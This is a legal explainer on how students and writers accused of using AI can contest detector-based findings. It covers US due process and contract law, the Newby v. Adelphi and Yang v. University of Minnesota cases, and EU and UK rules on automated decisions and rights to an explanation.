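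An accusation of AI use looks disciplinary, because who wrote an essay is a question of fact. But the evidence is often a teacher's opinion that the prose is beyond the student, which an institution can present as academic expertise. An adviser should look at the reason for the penalty instead of its label. A zero for a poor argument is an academic judgement, but a zero for using a chatbot is an allegation of cheating, even if the grade is the only penalty. A court may still be reluctant to intervene over one mark, since students rarely have a property right in a particular grade.

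### The same flag with two penalties

Suppose a state university flags an essay and puts a written warning in the student's file. The student can stay enrolled, so the private interest is small, and due process may not protect it. In Paul v. Davis (1976), the Supreme Court held that damage to reputation alone is not a loss of liberty or property. But the risk of error may be large. In the earlier example where 2% of essays were AI-written, 35% of the flagged students were innocent. A short meeting at which the student shows drafts could clear many of them with little effort from the university. If due process applies to the warning, a conversation of the kind Goss requires would probably satisfy it.

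A warning can have serious consequences later. Some codes impose a much harsher penalty for a second offence, and professional schools and licensing bodies often ask applicants about past discipline. If a warning has consequences like these, the student has a stronger claim to a proper hearing on the first accusation.

Now suppose the university wants to expel the student over the same flag. The evidence is no better, but the student could lose years of study, the tuition already paid and a career. A foreign student may also lose the right to stay in the country. The burden on the university is greater too, since a formal hearing takes staff away from other work, but expulsions are rare and most universities already have hearing panels. On these facts the Mathews factors favour written notice, time to prepare, access to the evidence and a hearing before people who did not bring the charge.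 Federal courts had required notice and some kind of hearing for expulsion from a public college since Dixon v. Alabama State Board of Education (1961), a case about students who had taken part in civil rights protests.

Federal appeals courts disagree about cross-examination. In Doe v. Baum (2018), a sexual misconduct case, the Sixth Circuit required public universities to allow it when the outcome depends on whom the panel believes. In Haidak v. University of Massachusetts (2019), the First Circuit allowed the panel to ask the questions instead. An accused student who wants to cross-examine the teacher therefore has a better argument in Michigan than in Massachusetts, but neither ruling explains how to question an AI detector's output.

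Judges sometimes treat the Mathews test as a cost-benefit calculation. Judge Richard Posner did so in Van Harken v. City of Chicago (1997), which asked whether police officers had to attend hearings about parking tickets. On this view, a safeguard is worth requiring when

fall in the chance of a wrongful penalty × harm of that penalty > cost of the safeguard

Suppose a detector flags 100 students, 35 of whom are innocent. A half-hour meeting with each student would take 50 staff hours, or two hours per student cleared if the meetings cleared 25 of the innocent students. If the remaining 75 then went before a five-person panel whose members each spent six hours on a case, the panel would take 2,250 hours, or 450 hours per student cleared if it cleared five more. A university could reasonably refuse to spend 450 hours to prevent one mistaken warning, but a mistaken expulsion may do enough harm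 to justify that time. The numbers of students cleared are guesses, and the panel would take less time if some students admitted at the meeting that they had used AI.

The legal scholar Jerry Mashaw objected soon after the Mathews ruling that this kind of calculation leaves out dignity. People have an interest in answering an accusation even when the answer would not change the result. The objection has some force here, because a student who did paste in a paragraph may still want to explain that the instructions were unclear.

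### Private schools and universities

Students at private universities usually have to rely on what the university promised them. Courts often treat the relationship as a contract and read the student handbook as part of it. In New York, a judge can also review decisions by public agencies and private universities through a special proceeding under Article 78 of the state's civil procedure rules.

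The judge in such a proceeding asks whether the university acted arbitrarily and whether it substantially followed its own rules. A decision is arbitrary if it lacks a sound basis in reason or ignores the facts. The judge does not decide who wrote the essay, so a student can win without proving authorship or lose despite being innocent.

An adviser should therefore collect every code, handbook and policy in force on the day of the accusation. A school may promise little in its academic integrity policy but promise an adviser, a hearing or a standard of proof in its general conduct code. A missed deadline or a skipped meeting can matter more in court than a strong argument about false positives.

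Private universities get this latitude because courts regard teachers as better judges of academic work and because private bodies are free to set their own rules. But the approach lets a university reduce its legal risk by promising less. Students have little power to negotiate, and few read the disciplinary code before they enrol.

Protection also varies by state. In California, private schools owe students a "fair procedure". LCW's *Court Rules That University Must Expunge Record For Student* (2026), a note by a law firm that advises schools, describes this as notice of the charges and an opportunity to respond. The firm also recommends an appeal in serious cases. Students have less protection in Connecticut, where the state Supreme Court held in Gupta v. New Britain General Hospital (1996) that courts should generally not hear contract claims about the quality of academic decisions, with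 exceptions such as the breach of a specific promise.

Federal discrimination law applies to private universities that take federal money, as nearly all do. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act covers race and national origin, Title IX covers sex, and Section 504 of the Rehabilitation Act covers disability. But in Alexander v. Sandoval (2001), the Supreme Court held that individuals can sue under Title VI only for intentional discrimination. A student who shows that a detector wrongly flags non-native speakers more often must therefore also show that the university meant to treat them differently. Disability law gives students another route because it requires reasonable accommodations, whatever the university intended.

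### Freelancers and private employees

Most private employees in the United States work "at will", which means their employer can dismiss them for any reason the law does not forbid. That usually includes a mistaken belief that they used AI. Montana is the main exception because its law requires good cause for dismissal after a probationary period.

Union members have more protection because many union agreements require just cause for dismissal and send disputes to an independent arbitrator, who can ask how reliable the detector is. Under NLRB v. J. Weingarten (1975), unionised workers can also ask for a representative at an interview that might lead to discipline. In Cleveland Board of Education v. Loudermill (1985), the Supreme Court recognised that public employees whom the law protects from dismissal without cause have a constitutional right to notice, an explanation of the evidence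 and a chance to reply before they are dismissed. A press officer at a state agency may therefore have a constitutional right to answer a detector flag, while a reporter at a private newspaper would not.

A freelancer can normally rely only on the contract. The client can stop commissioning work at any time without giving the freelancer a hearing. If the client refuses to pay for finished work, the freelancer can sue for the fee, and New York's Freelance Isn't Free Act increases what a successful freelancer can recover. The client may reply that the freelancer broke a promise not to use AI, and a court would then have to decide how much the AI detector's flag proves.

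Defamation law gives writers limited help. Someone who falsely tells others that an author used AI may be liable, but a post that shows a detector's score may accurately report what the software displayed. A letter that only raises doubts, like the agent's letter about Kathryn O'Connor Mertens's novel, would be hard to challenge. Writers have the most power before they sign a contract, when they can ask for a clause that gives them notice if a detector flags their work, time to produce drafts and an agreed person to judge the drafts.

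### Newby v. Adelphi: a private university that broke its own rules

The clearest court victory for a student is *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ* (2026), from Nassau County Supreme Court. Orion Newby, who is autistic, entered Adelphi, a private university in New York, in August 2024 and joined its Bridges programme for students with autism and related conditions. A Bridges tutor helped him with an essay for a world civilisation course, which he handed in on November 7. Ten days later the professor, Micah Oelze, gave it a zero.

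Oelze and Newby met on November 20, and Newby denied using AI to write the essay. On the same day Oelze reported him to Michael Lacombe, the university's academic integrity officer, citing a Turnitin score of 100% and saying that Newby had admitted using Grammarly, a writing assistant. Newby sent written objections at once. His parents had run the essay through two other detectors, Grammarly's and ZeroGPT, and he reported that both gave it a 0% chance of being AI-written.

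On December 3 Lacombe sent a notice stating that Oelze had found Newby responsible. Newby had to attend a plagiarism workshop within 30 days or the university would block his registration. The next day Oelze emailed Newby to say he had expected the integrity office to make its own decision, but the system "defaults you as responsible unless you contest the claim again". He advised Newby to write back that he had not used AI. Newby appealed on December 5, complaining that he had not had a fair hearing or an adviser. Lacombe rejected the appeal two days later, saying that a group of faculty had reviewed the report and found the professor's evidence sufficient.

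On January 28, 2026, Justice Randy Sue Marber annulled both decisions, calling the violation and the denied appeal "without valid basis and devoid of reason". The judge gave four grounds:

- Oelze's email undermined the accusation on which everything else rested.
- Adelphi's Code of Conduct promised students an adviser of their choice, and Newby did not get one. Adelphi argued that only its separate Code of Academic Integrity applied, but the judge found that the conduct code covered plagiarism as well.
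- Lacombe did not consider the two contrary detector results, although the code required a meaningful opportunity to be heard and a finding based on the preponderance of the relevant information.
- Lacombe had issued the decision and also heard the appeal, which made the promised appeal meaningless.

The ground based on the email is the most debatable, because Oelze wrote only that he had expected someone else to decide, not that the essay was Newby's own work. The other three grounds apply more widely, because each depends on a promise in Adelphi's rules that other universities' rules may also contain.

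The court ruled for Newby because an officer who had to weigh the relevant information had ignored some of it. It did not decide whether Turnitin was reliable or find that ZeroGPT and Grammarly were right, and Newby did not need to show that they were.

The judge ordered Adelphi to clear Newby's record and rescind the sanction. Newby had also asked for his tuition and costs, but the judge denied every request the order did not specifically address.

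The judge refused Adelphi's motion to dismiss and granted Newby's petition in the same decision, without waiting for the university's formal answer, because the papers already set out the facts fully. *AI and Plagiarism in Higher Education*, a guide from the law firm Steptoe, reports only the refusal to dismiss, which makes the ruling sound preliminary. Other accounts call the case federal, an error that GradPilot's *AI Cheating Lawsuits Tracker* (2026) corrects. Despite its name, New York's Supreme Court is a state trial court, so judges elsewhere are free to disagree with it.

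New York normally allows four months to bring an Article 78 proceeding after a decision becomes final. Newby filed on July 18, 2025, more than seven months after Lacombe rejected the appeal, and the judge did not discuss the delay. Another student who files that late could lose if the university objects promptly.

### Yang v. University of Minnesota: a fuller hearing

Haishan Yang lost in state and federal court. He was a doctoral student in health economics at the University of Minnesota, a public institution, and on August 5, 2024, he took an eight-hour preliminary exam that allowed class materials but banned AI. The four faculty members who graded it suspected he had used ChatGPT. According to LCW's *Federal Court Upholds University’s Disciplinary Process in AI Misconduct Case* (2025), they thought the answers were unlike his earlier writing and found ideas in them that the course had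 not covered. They also entered the questions into ChatGPT and found nearly identical examples and phrasing in its answers.

Yang sent a 35-page reply. The university let him choose between accepting expulsion and having a formal hearing. He chose the hearing, which took place on November 15. An advocate represented him, and both sides presented exhibits and cross-examined witnesses. The five-member panel unanimously found against him. He appealed to a different official, Vice Provost Scott Lanyon, who upheld the expulsion on January 7, 2025. Yang also lost his student immigration status.

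Accounts differ on how much GPTZero mattered. Minding the Campus' *UMN Expels Student for AI Use, Yet Faculty Practices Go Unchecked* (2025), an article on an opinion site, reported that the hearing relied heavily on the detector. Brown (2026), in *U of M expulsion over alleged AI cheating upheld on appeal*, reported that the panel did not rely on detector evidence, but credited the graders' ability to recognise AI writing and pointed to irrelevant sources, missing citations, repeated excuses and inconsistent testimony. Both could be partly true, because Yang complained on appeal that the panel had admitted an AI-probability score, so the panel had the score even if it did not base its finding on it. Brown's account deserves more weight because it follows the appeal ruling, and on that account the case is neither an approval nor a rejection of GPTZero.

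The Minnesota Court of Appeals affirmed the expulsion on February 2, 2026, in case A25-0342. Yang had argued that the university broke its own hearing rules by interrupting him, limiting his cross-examination and imposing time limits. He also said he had received a link to some of the AI-generated evidence only at the end of the hearing. The court found no breach of the rules. It noted that he had known about the AI evidence for months and had been able to challenge it at a full hearing.

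In reviewing the facts, the court asked only whether substantial evidence supported the finding, which is easier for a university to show than proving the case again. This test also left the graders' skill at spotting AI writing largely unexamined, although the studies described earlier found that this skill varies greatly between readers.

In the federal case, Yang asked for more than $4 million and his place back. The judge dismissed the case on October 31, 2025. To support his claim that the expulsion was irrational (a violation of "substantive" due process), Yang had to show bad faith or a substantial departure from accepted academic norms, and he showed neither. On procedure, the judge found that notice, an advocate, the chance to present evidence and an appeal were enough. The judge also found the procedural claim premature, because Yang had not yet used all his remedies under Minnesota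 law.

LCW reports that the judge dismissed the case without prejudice, which would let Yang file again. Mealey's *Due Process Claim Dismissed In Expelled Student's AI Cheating Case* (2025) reports that the judge dismissed the substantive claim with prejudice, which would prevent Yang from refiling it. Most likely, the judge permanently dismissed the substantive claim but left Yang free to refile the procedural claim, which was premature.

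At the hearing, Yang's advocate tried to generate new ChatGPT answers to show that the university's comparison was unreliable. The chair stopped the demonstration because, she said, the committee "does not create new evidence" at hearings. An accused student should therefore run such tests beforehand and submit the results with the other exhibits.

Yang also brought a privacy complaint, alleging that staff had wrongly given his data to ChatGPT and an AI detection tool. The Minnesota Office of Administrative Hearings' *Order of Dismissal* (2025) rejected it. The judge noted that Yang had cited no law that barred the university from using AI software to investigate cheating, and that the exam answers in his exhibits did not identify him. The ruling applied only one state's data law, and an essay with the student's name on it might be treated differently.

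| | Newby | Yang |
|---|---|---|
| Institution | Private | Public |
| Penalty | Plagiarism workshop | Expulsion |
| Main evidence | Turnitin score of 100% | Graders' testimony, comparison with ChatGPT, doubtful sources |
| Help for the student | No adviser, despite the code | An advocate at the hearing |
| Response to the student's evidence | Officer ignored two contrary detector results | Panel heard exhibits and witnesses |
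| Who heard the appeal | The officer who issued the decision | A vice provost who was not on the panel |
| Result in court | Decision annulled | Expulsion upheld |

The Adelphi student faced a much lighter penalty than Yang, and the university owed him no constitutional due process. He won because Adelphi had promised protections that it did not deliver. Minnesota had to meet the constitutional standard as well as its own rules, and it had given Yang enough procedure to satisfy both.

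### Cases without a final result

Four other students have taken similar disputes to federal court. The docket numbers below come from GradPilot, which sells essay-checking software and so has a commercial interest in the subject. Its tracker covers developments up to May 2026, and later reports fill some of the gaps.

| Case | Court and number | Dispute | Last reported stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harris v. Hingham | Massachusetts, 1:24-cv-12437 | Detention and a low grade for a high-school history project | Injunction refused, November 2024; no final ruling reported by May 2026 |
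| Rignol v. Yale | Connecticut, 3:25-cv-00159 | One-year suspension from an executive MBA | Injunction refused, May 2025; still pending in July 2026 |
| Doe v. University of Michigan | Eastern Michigan, 2:26-cv-10451 | Probation and a reflective essay | Injunction refused, May 2026; pseudonym refused, July 2026 |
| Kato v. Palo Alto Unified School District | Northern California, 5:26-cv-04078 | School essay that Turnitin scored 76% AI | Filed May 2026; pending |

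In Harris, the parents wanted the court to remove a Saturday detention from their son's record and raise his history grade from a C-plus to a B. The school replied that it had repeatedly taught him how to use and cite AI, according to Libertarian Guide's *Court Refuses to Set Aside Discipline of Student for Submitting AI-Generated Assignment*, a repost of a law blog. The assignment contained material the AI had invented, which is much stronger evidence than a detector's score. The judge found that the school had reasonably concluded that the boy broke the rules.

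Thierry Rignol's dispute with Yale began after he submitted a 30-page exam answer, while most students had written about 20 pages. Poets&Quants for Execs' *Judge Denies Injunction in Yale EMBA Student’s AI-Linked Suspension* reports that a teaching assistant flagged it and that faculty then checked it with a detector and compared it with ChatGPT's answers. Yale says that he ignored requests for his original files. Sever (2026), in *When the Algorithm Is Wrong*, adds that he was reportedly suspended for not being forthcoming in the investigation rather than for cheating. An accusation that begins with a detector can therefore end in a penalty that no longer depends on it. Rignol, a native French speaker, alleges national-origin bias and breach of contract, and says that Yale pressed him to confess falsely.

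According to Law360's *Judge Won't Enjoin Suspension In Yale Student AI Cheating Case* (2025), the judge refused to reinstate Rignol because reinstatement would not clear his name or change his visa status. Law360's *Rignol v. Yale University et al* (2025) records that in November 2025 she paused the exchange of evidence while she considered Yale's request to dismiss the suit. If she dismisses it, Rignol may never see the university's internal records about the detector.

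The Michigan student's case involves no commercial detector. GradPilot reports her allegation that the instructor gave an AI system her own outline, then treated the resemblance between its essay and hers as proof. If so, the test proved almost nothing, because two essays written from the same outline should be similar. She is suing under disability law as well as due process, arguing that writing traits connected with her anxiety and obsessive-compulsive disorder can look like AI. Reason reports that the judge made her sue under her own name, despite her fear that the accusation would harm her career as a physician. Courts refuse most requests for anonymity in cases about academic discipline, so other students who sue will probably have to use their names too.

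Takashi Kato is suing over his son's essay on *The Crucible*. He says that administrators ran a handwritten rewrite through Turnitin without the family's consent. He also alleges sex and race discrimination, and says the software flagged boys in the class far more often than girls. That difference may be hard to use as evidence, because it comes from a single class and some of the flags may have been correct. Under *Sandoval*, which courts have generally extended to Title IX, he would also have to show that the discrimination was intentional.

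### What wins, what loses and what no court has decided

Students have lost when the institution had evidence beyond the detector and gave them a real chance to answer it. They have also struggled to get quick help from the courts. The judges in Harris, Rignol and Doe all refused to suspend the penalty while the case continued. Yang, who represented himself, also lost his early requests, and the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota (2025) struck out one motion because he had not filed the required papers. Even Newby waited 14 months between the zero and the ruling. Most students will therefore do better to try to win inside the institution, as the University of Houston-Downtown student did, and to treat a lawsuit as a last resort.

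The evidence for what wins is thinner, because it consists of one trial-court decision. Newby's successful arguments do suggest what an adviser should look for in the file:

- The decision letter reports the accuser's conclusion and gives no sign that anyone else considered the case.
- The student sent contrary evidence, and the reasons never mention it.
- A code promises an adviser, a meeting or a standard of proof, and the institution did not provide it.
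- The same name is on the decision and on the rejected appeal.
- The accuser has since expressed doubt, or has misunderstood what would happen to the report.

An accused student can make these failures easier to prove by asking for each promised protection in writing and keeping the reply. Newby asked about the adviser this way in an email on December 5.

No court had ruled on the reliability of any detector by May 2026, according to GradPilot. Courts also have not yet decided whether a flag alone can support a finding. Turnitin's score was nearly all the evidence against Newby, but the judge annulled the decision for other reasons. In Yang's case, the panel had a good deal of other evidence.

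Courts have also not settled whether due process entitles a student to inspect or test a confidential detector. Under the Mathews test, students can argue that a check by an independent expert could reduce errors at a modest cost. Vendors and universities can answer that reviewing drafts and interviewing the student would reduce errors at a lower cost. The closest precedents are criminal cases about secret algorithms, where far more is at stake.

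No court has decided whether it is unlawful discrimination to keep using a detector after learning that it wrongly flags one group more often. A university that ignored its own test results would be in a weaker position than one that had never run a test, even though knowing about the gap is not the same as intending to discriminate. That could discourage universities from testing their detectors. Sever adds that courts have not settled how much an institution owes a student when it relied on a flawed detector.

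## Finding the procedure that European and British law requires

Data protection law in the European Union binds private universities, state schools and publishers alike, whereas in the United States an accused student's rights depend first on whether the accuser is a public body. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, covers almost any organisation that handles information about identifiable people. Under the regulation, the "controller" is the organisation that decides why and how to use the information, which for a flagged essay is normally the university. Britain kept its own copy of the regulation after leaving the EU and has since rewritten part of it.

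Data protection law mainly helps the accused get the evidence and an explanation. It has few rules on how to run a hearing or how much proof a panel needs, so those rules come from national law. The EU's 2024 AI Act adds another right to an explanation, but that right will probably not help most flagged students.

### Getting a copy of the evidence

Under Article 15 of the GDPR, anyone can ask a controller for a copy of the personal data it holds about them, whether or not software made the decision. In Nowak (2017), the EU's Court of Justice held that a trainee accountant's exam script and the examiner's comments on it were his personal data. A detector report on a named student's essay should likewise count as personal data, because it concerns what that student did. The accused student can therefore ask for the score, the highlighted report and the emails in which staff discussed them,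 though the university may black out details about other people.

The first copy of the personal data is free. The controller normally has a month to reply, so a student with a hearing in ten days should also ask for the evidence under the university's own rules.

The accused doesn't have to give a reason for the request. In FT v DW (2023), the Court held that a patient who suspected his dentist of mistakes could demand his records even if he wanted them for a legal claim. The right also helps people outside education. Kathryn O'Connor Mertens, for example, could ask for the Pangram result from the British publisher that reportedly scanned her novel.

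### Article 22, element by element

Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to "a decision based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An accused person has to show that a decision was made, that no human had a real part in it, and that its effect on them was serious enough.

The word "decision" is broad. A zero or an expulsion clearly counts, and so might an automatic block on registration. A referral to an integrity office is also a decision of a sort, but its effect probably isn't serious enough to meet the legal test because the student may still be cleared.

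"Solely" is the hardest element to satisfy because a lecturer is nearly always involved before a penalty is imposed, but the lecturer's part counts only if it is meaningful. Under guidelines that Europe's data protection authorities adopted in 2018, the reviewer should have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied this test in 2023 to drivers whose accounts Uber had closed for suspected fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found their part little more than symbolic. A lecturer who copies "75% AI" from a report into a referral form without reading the essay has done about as little.

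The 2018 guidelines give access to education, such as university admission, as an example of a significant effect. Expulsion or a lost year should therefore qualify. A written warning probably doesn't, unless the code imposes a harsher penalty next time. For a freelancer, the answer depends largely on how much of their income came from the client.

If all three elements are present, the decision is unlawful unless one of three exceptions applies, and the accused does not have to object first:

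- The decision is necessary for a contract with the person. Universities will struggle to show this, because a lecturer can look into suspected cheating without letting software decide.
- EU or national law authorises the decision and contains suitable safeguards. A university's own handbook is not obviously a law of this kind.
- The person has given explicit consent. A student who must tick a box to submit an essay has little real choice, so the consent is doubtful.

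Schools have even less room, because the GDPR's preamble says that such decisions should not concern children.

### SCHUFA and the teacher who nearly always agrees

SCHUFA (C-634/21, 2023) provides the best argument that a detector's score can itself be the decision. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and passes the scores to lenders. A lender refused a loan to an applicant known as OQ, who then asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. The agency gave the score and a general outline of its method, but withheld the details as a trade secret. It also argued that only the lenders made decisions.

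The Court of Justice disagreed and held that producing the score was an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when choosing whether to make, carry out or end a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to a refusal almost every time. The Court was worried about a gap in protection, because the lender made the decision but could not explain the score, and SCHUFA, which could explain it, claimed to decide nothing.

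A university and a detector vendor can leave the same gap. The lecturer can't explain why the software flagged the essay, and the vendor, which may know more, says the educator decides. If the lecturer fails nearly every student whose essay is flagged, the score determines the grade in practice. The Court read "decision" broadly so that organisations couldn't escape Article 22 by splitting the work between them, and that reasoning isn't specific to lending.

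The university has good replies. The ruling concerned a credit agency and a contractual relationship with a third party, whereas a university that scans essays itself is often the controller at both stages. Unlike a lender, who may have only the score, a lecturer has the essay, knows the student and can ask for drafts. If a flag only opens an investigation, the panel's finding is a separate decision with its own evidence.

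The rate at which staff uphold flags isn't enough to show whether they are reviewing them carefully, because that rate also depends on how many essays were AI-written. In the earlier example, a careful lecturer would uphold about 96 flags in every 100 if 20% of essays were AI-written, but only about 65 if 2% were. A department that upholds 96 in 100 could be doing good work if the share is 20%, but it is almost certainly copying the software if the share is 2%.

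An adviser should therefore ask what staff did before they agreed with the flag. If they read the drafts, met the student and can name cases they dropped, Article 22 probably does not apply. If the file contains only a score and a form letter, the student has a good argument that it does, regardless of the university's policy on human judgement. The Court of Justice has not yet ruled on a detector, so a university can't be sure how a court would decide.

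The legal duties fall on the "controller", which is the university if the vendor scans essays only on its instructions. The vendor is then a "processor", and the GDPR requires their contract to oblige the vendor to help answer requests like the accused student's. A university should check this clause before it buys a detector, because it can't explain a score if the vendor refuses to discuss it.

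### The safeguards in Article 22(3)

If a contract or explicit consent makes the automated decision lawful, the controller must still, at a minimum, let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view, and contest the decision.

Human intervention has to come from the controller, so a reply from the vendor's help desk is not enough. The reviewer needs the power to restore the grade and should not be the lecturer who relied on the score. If the reviewer only reruns the same detector on the essay, the result is another automated decision.

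The student's point of view can include drafts, notes, an account of which writing aids they used, or an objection that the rules allowed the help they had. To contest the decision, they also need a reviewer who considers those points and can reverse the result, which a web form that returns a standard refusal does not provide. Where a national law authorises the automated decision, that law must itself contain the safeguards.

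### Dun & Bradstreet Austria and the right to an explanation

People can't contest a decision well if they don't know how the controller reached it. Article 15(1)(h) therefore entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions that fall under Article 22. The Court of Justice of the EU explained what that means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided on 27 February 2025.

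A mobile phone company refused a woman known as CK a €10-a-month contract because an automated check by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found that she was not creditworthy. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to explain the result. The agency challenged the order in court, claiming a trade secret, and lost in October 2019. It had told CK that it gave certain data about her "equal weighting", and the information it sent her suggested that her credit standing was very good. CK was still trying to enforce the 2019 ruling when the case reached the Court of Justice.

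The Court held that CK had "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the system worked and of the result it gave her. Even if the system is complex, the controller must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, clearly enough for the person to understand which of their data it used and how. A complex formula is not enough, and neither is a detailed account of every step, because most people could not understand either. For a credit profile, the judges suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result.

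Because of the word "actually", it is not enough to tell the accused how the process is supposed to run. If a university writes that staff weigh every flag against the student's earlier work, but the lecturer never opened that work, the university has not explained the decision.

Austrian law had generally denied people access to information when disclosure would expose a trade secret. The Court held that a country may not settle the question in advance like this. A controller that claims secrecy must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which balances the interests and decides how much of it, if any, the accused may see, so the vendor alone does not decide whether the information is a secret.

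The right has two weaknesses for someone accused over an essay. Enforcing it is slow. More than five years passed between CK's first court victory and the Court's answer, and a student may need an explanation within weeks. The right also depends on Article 22, so a university can avoid the duty by showing that a person really made the decision. The text requires controllers to give the information "at least" for Article 22 decisions, which leaves some room to argue that the duty extends to others, but the judgment concerned only Article 22 decisions.

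### What the answer would contain for a flagged essay

Suppose a university's detector scores text in 300-word passages, much as Pangram does. It flags three of the four passages in a 1,200-word essay, so the score is 75%. The university gives a zero to every essay that scores above 20%, and the lecturer has no real say. The table shows how the university could answer a request under Article 15(1)(h).

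| What the student needs to know | A sufficient answer | An answer that falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Data used | The 1,200 words of the main text, without the bibliography. The software did not use the student's name, nationality or earlier work | "Your submission" |
| Procedure | The software scored four passages and flagged the second, third and fourth, so the result was 75% | The model's formula, or a log of every calculation |
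| Principles | Developers trained the model on human and AI writing, and it scores a passage by its resemblance to each. It did not match the essay to a source or find a hidden mark | "Advanced linguistic analysis" |
| What would have changed the result | The essay would have escaped the zero only if the software had flagged none of the passages, because one in four already gives 25% | "A lower score" |
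| Role in the decision | The university's rule turns any score above 20% into a zero, and no one read the essay first | "Staff consider all the evidence" |

The row on what would have changed the result is less useful here than in a credit case. If CK learned that a higher income would have got her the contract, she would know something relevant about why the company refused. But rewording an essay can lower its score without changing who wrote it. The student can still learn from the answer which passages to defend, and that a single flagged passage is enough under the 20% limit.

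The Court's list doesn't include error rates. A student can argue that they belong in the answer anyway, because the explanation is meant to let people contest the decision effectively, and 75% means little unless the student knows how often the tool flags human writing. The university can reply that an error rate describes the tool's general performance and isn't part of the procedure applied to this essay. The student's argument seems stronger, and the preamble supports it by saying that controllers should use sound statistical methods and keep the risk of error low. No ruling has settled the question.

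### What the omnibus would change

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, which would amend several of the EU's digital laws, partly to make compliance cheaper for businesses. It would rewrite Article 22 as a list of the cases in which solely automated decisions are allowed. The main change would let a controller treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it instead.

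A university could then argue more easily that automatic checks are part of its contract with students. The decision would have to be necessary for the contract, though, and a university might struggle to show this for a grade of zero based only on a detector score. The three safeguards would still apply, so the student could demand that a person look at the case.

Another part of the proposal, which may matter more to the accused, would let controllers refuse or charge for an access request when someone abuses the right for purposes other than protecting their data. A student who asks for a detector report to prepare an appeal could face that objection, although under FT v DW a similar motive is no obstacle today.

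The proposal is not yet law. The European Parliament's industry and civil liberties committees share responsibility for it, according to the Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*. The member states agreed their position on October 21, 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). The next stage is three-way talks between the Council, the Parliament and the Commission, as White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, sums up the Council's position as protecting business secrets and weakening data protection. The current Article 22 applies until an agreed text takes effect.

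### Whether the AI Act covers detectors

The AI Act puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, and Annex III lists the uses that count as high-risk. Point 3 covers four uses in education: (a) deciding on admissions, (b) evaluating learning outcomes, (c) assessing the right level of education for someone, and (d) monitoring and detecting prohibited behaviour by students during tests.

The classification matters because Article 86 gives people a right to a clear explanation of the part a high-risk system played in a decision, and of the main elements of that decision, if the effects on them are serious enough. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, it does not require the decision to be solely automated, so a student could use it if a human panel gave some weight to a detector. But Article 86 doesn't include a right to contest the decision, and it applies only where other EU law doesn't already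 give a right to such an explanation.

The EU postponed the rules for Annex III systems from August 2026 to December 2, 2027, so the right will be of little use to students before then. After that, whether students can use it will depend on whether the detector falls under point 3 of the annex.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published for consultation in May, suggest that most AI-text detectors will not count as high-risk under point 3(d). The education chapter doesn't mention these detectors, but it excludes checks of homework and essays for plagiarism or improper collaboration, because students do the work unsupervised and the check happens after submission, with no live monitoring. Those reasons apply equally to a detector that scans a finished essay.

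An AI detector used on its own probably falls outside point 3(b), which covers evaluating learning outcomes. The Commission defines that as judging knowledge and skills against a standard, whereas a detector estimates who wrote the text and does not measure whether the student understands the subject. There is still an argument for including detectors, because the Commission wants the point to cover systems that contribute to a final grade or significantly influence a student's path, and a flag that turns a pass into a fail does both. A detector may also be covered if a vendor builds it into a grading tool that lowers the proposed mark when the text looks like AI, because the Commission treats combined systems that shape a decision together as one.

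The Commission does, however, count monitoring of supervised tests as high-risk, whether on site or online, and it names keystroke analysis as one of the techniques. Software that records how a student types during an online exam and looks for pasted text is therefore likely to be covered. A student accused over an essay typed in an exam hall would have a claim to an explanation under the Act, but a student accused on similar evidence over an essay typed at home would not, even though both could face the same penalty.

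A covered system can still be exempt. For example, the draft exempts AI used only to confirm or deny the suspicion of a human invigilator who has noticed suspicious behaviour. A vendor might similarly describe its detector as a tool for teachers who already have doubts. The exemption is not available to systems that profile people, and adding a human to the process doesn't by itself change a system's classification.

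Writers may be better protected than students. Point 4 covers AI that employers use to monitor and evaluate workers' performance and behaviour, and to decide whether to end their contracts. The Commission would extend it to freelancers wherever AI affects their access to work. A platform that scans every article and stops offering jobs to writers whose work it flags could fall under this point if the vendor intended the detector for that use. A detector marketed only to schools would not become high-risk just because one editor bought a subscription.

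The Commission can still change its reading of the education rules, and even its final guidelines would not bind the courts. Anyone who relies on the draft guidelines should first check whether the Commission has adopted a final version.

### Britain after the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Britain's Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect in February 2026. A solely automated decision with a significant effect used to be unlawful unless it fitted an exception. It is now generally lawful if the controller provides safeguards. The controller must tell the person about the decision and let them make representations, contest it and obtain human intervention. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records, and this data could include a student's reflective essay about an illness.

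The Act also defines a decision as solely automated if "there is no meaningful human involvement" in taking it, and the controller must consider how far the decision relied on profiling. The minister can make regulations about what counts as meaningful. For a flagged essay, the question is therefore much the same as in the EU, namely whether the lecturer did anything that could have changed the outcome. But a British student who wins that argument is entitled only to a proper review, while a student in the EU can argue that the university should not have made the decision this way at all.

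British courts can consider SCHUFA and Dun & Bradstreet Austria but aren't bound by them, because both rulings came after Britain left the EU's legal system. Nowak came before that and British courts still give it weight, so British students can rely on it when they ask for a copy of the detector report.

Equality law may be more useful than data protection law to a British student who thinks the detector is biased. Under the Equality Act 2010, the student does not have to prove that the university intended to discriminate, as an American student usually would. A practice can be unlawful if it puts people of a particular nationality or ethnic origin at a disadvantage and the institution cannot justify it as a proportionate way of pursuing a legitimate aim. A university would probably defend its detector as a way of protecting honest students. It would then have to explain why it did not choose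 a less biased tool or rely on interviews.

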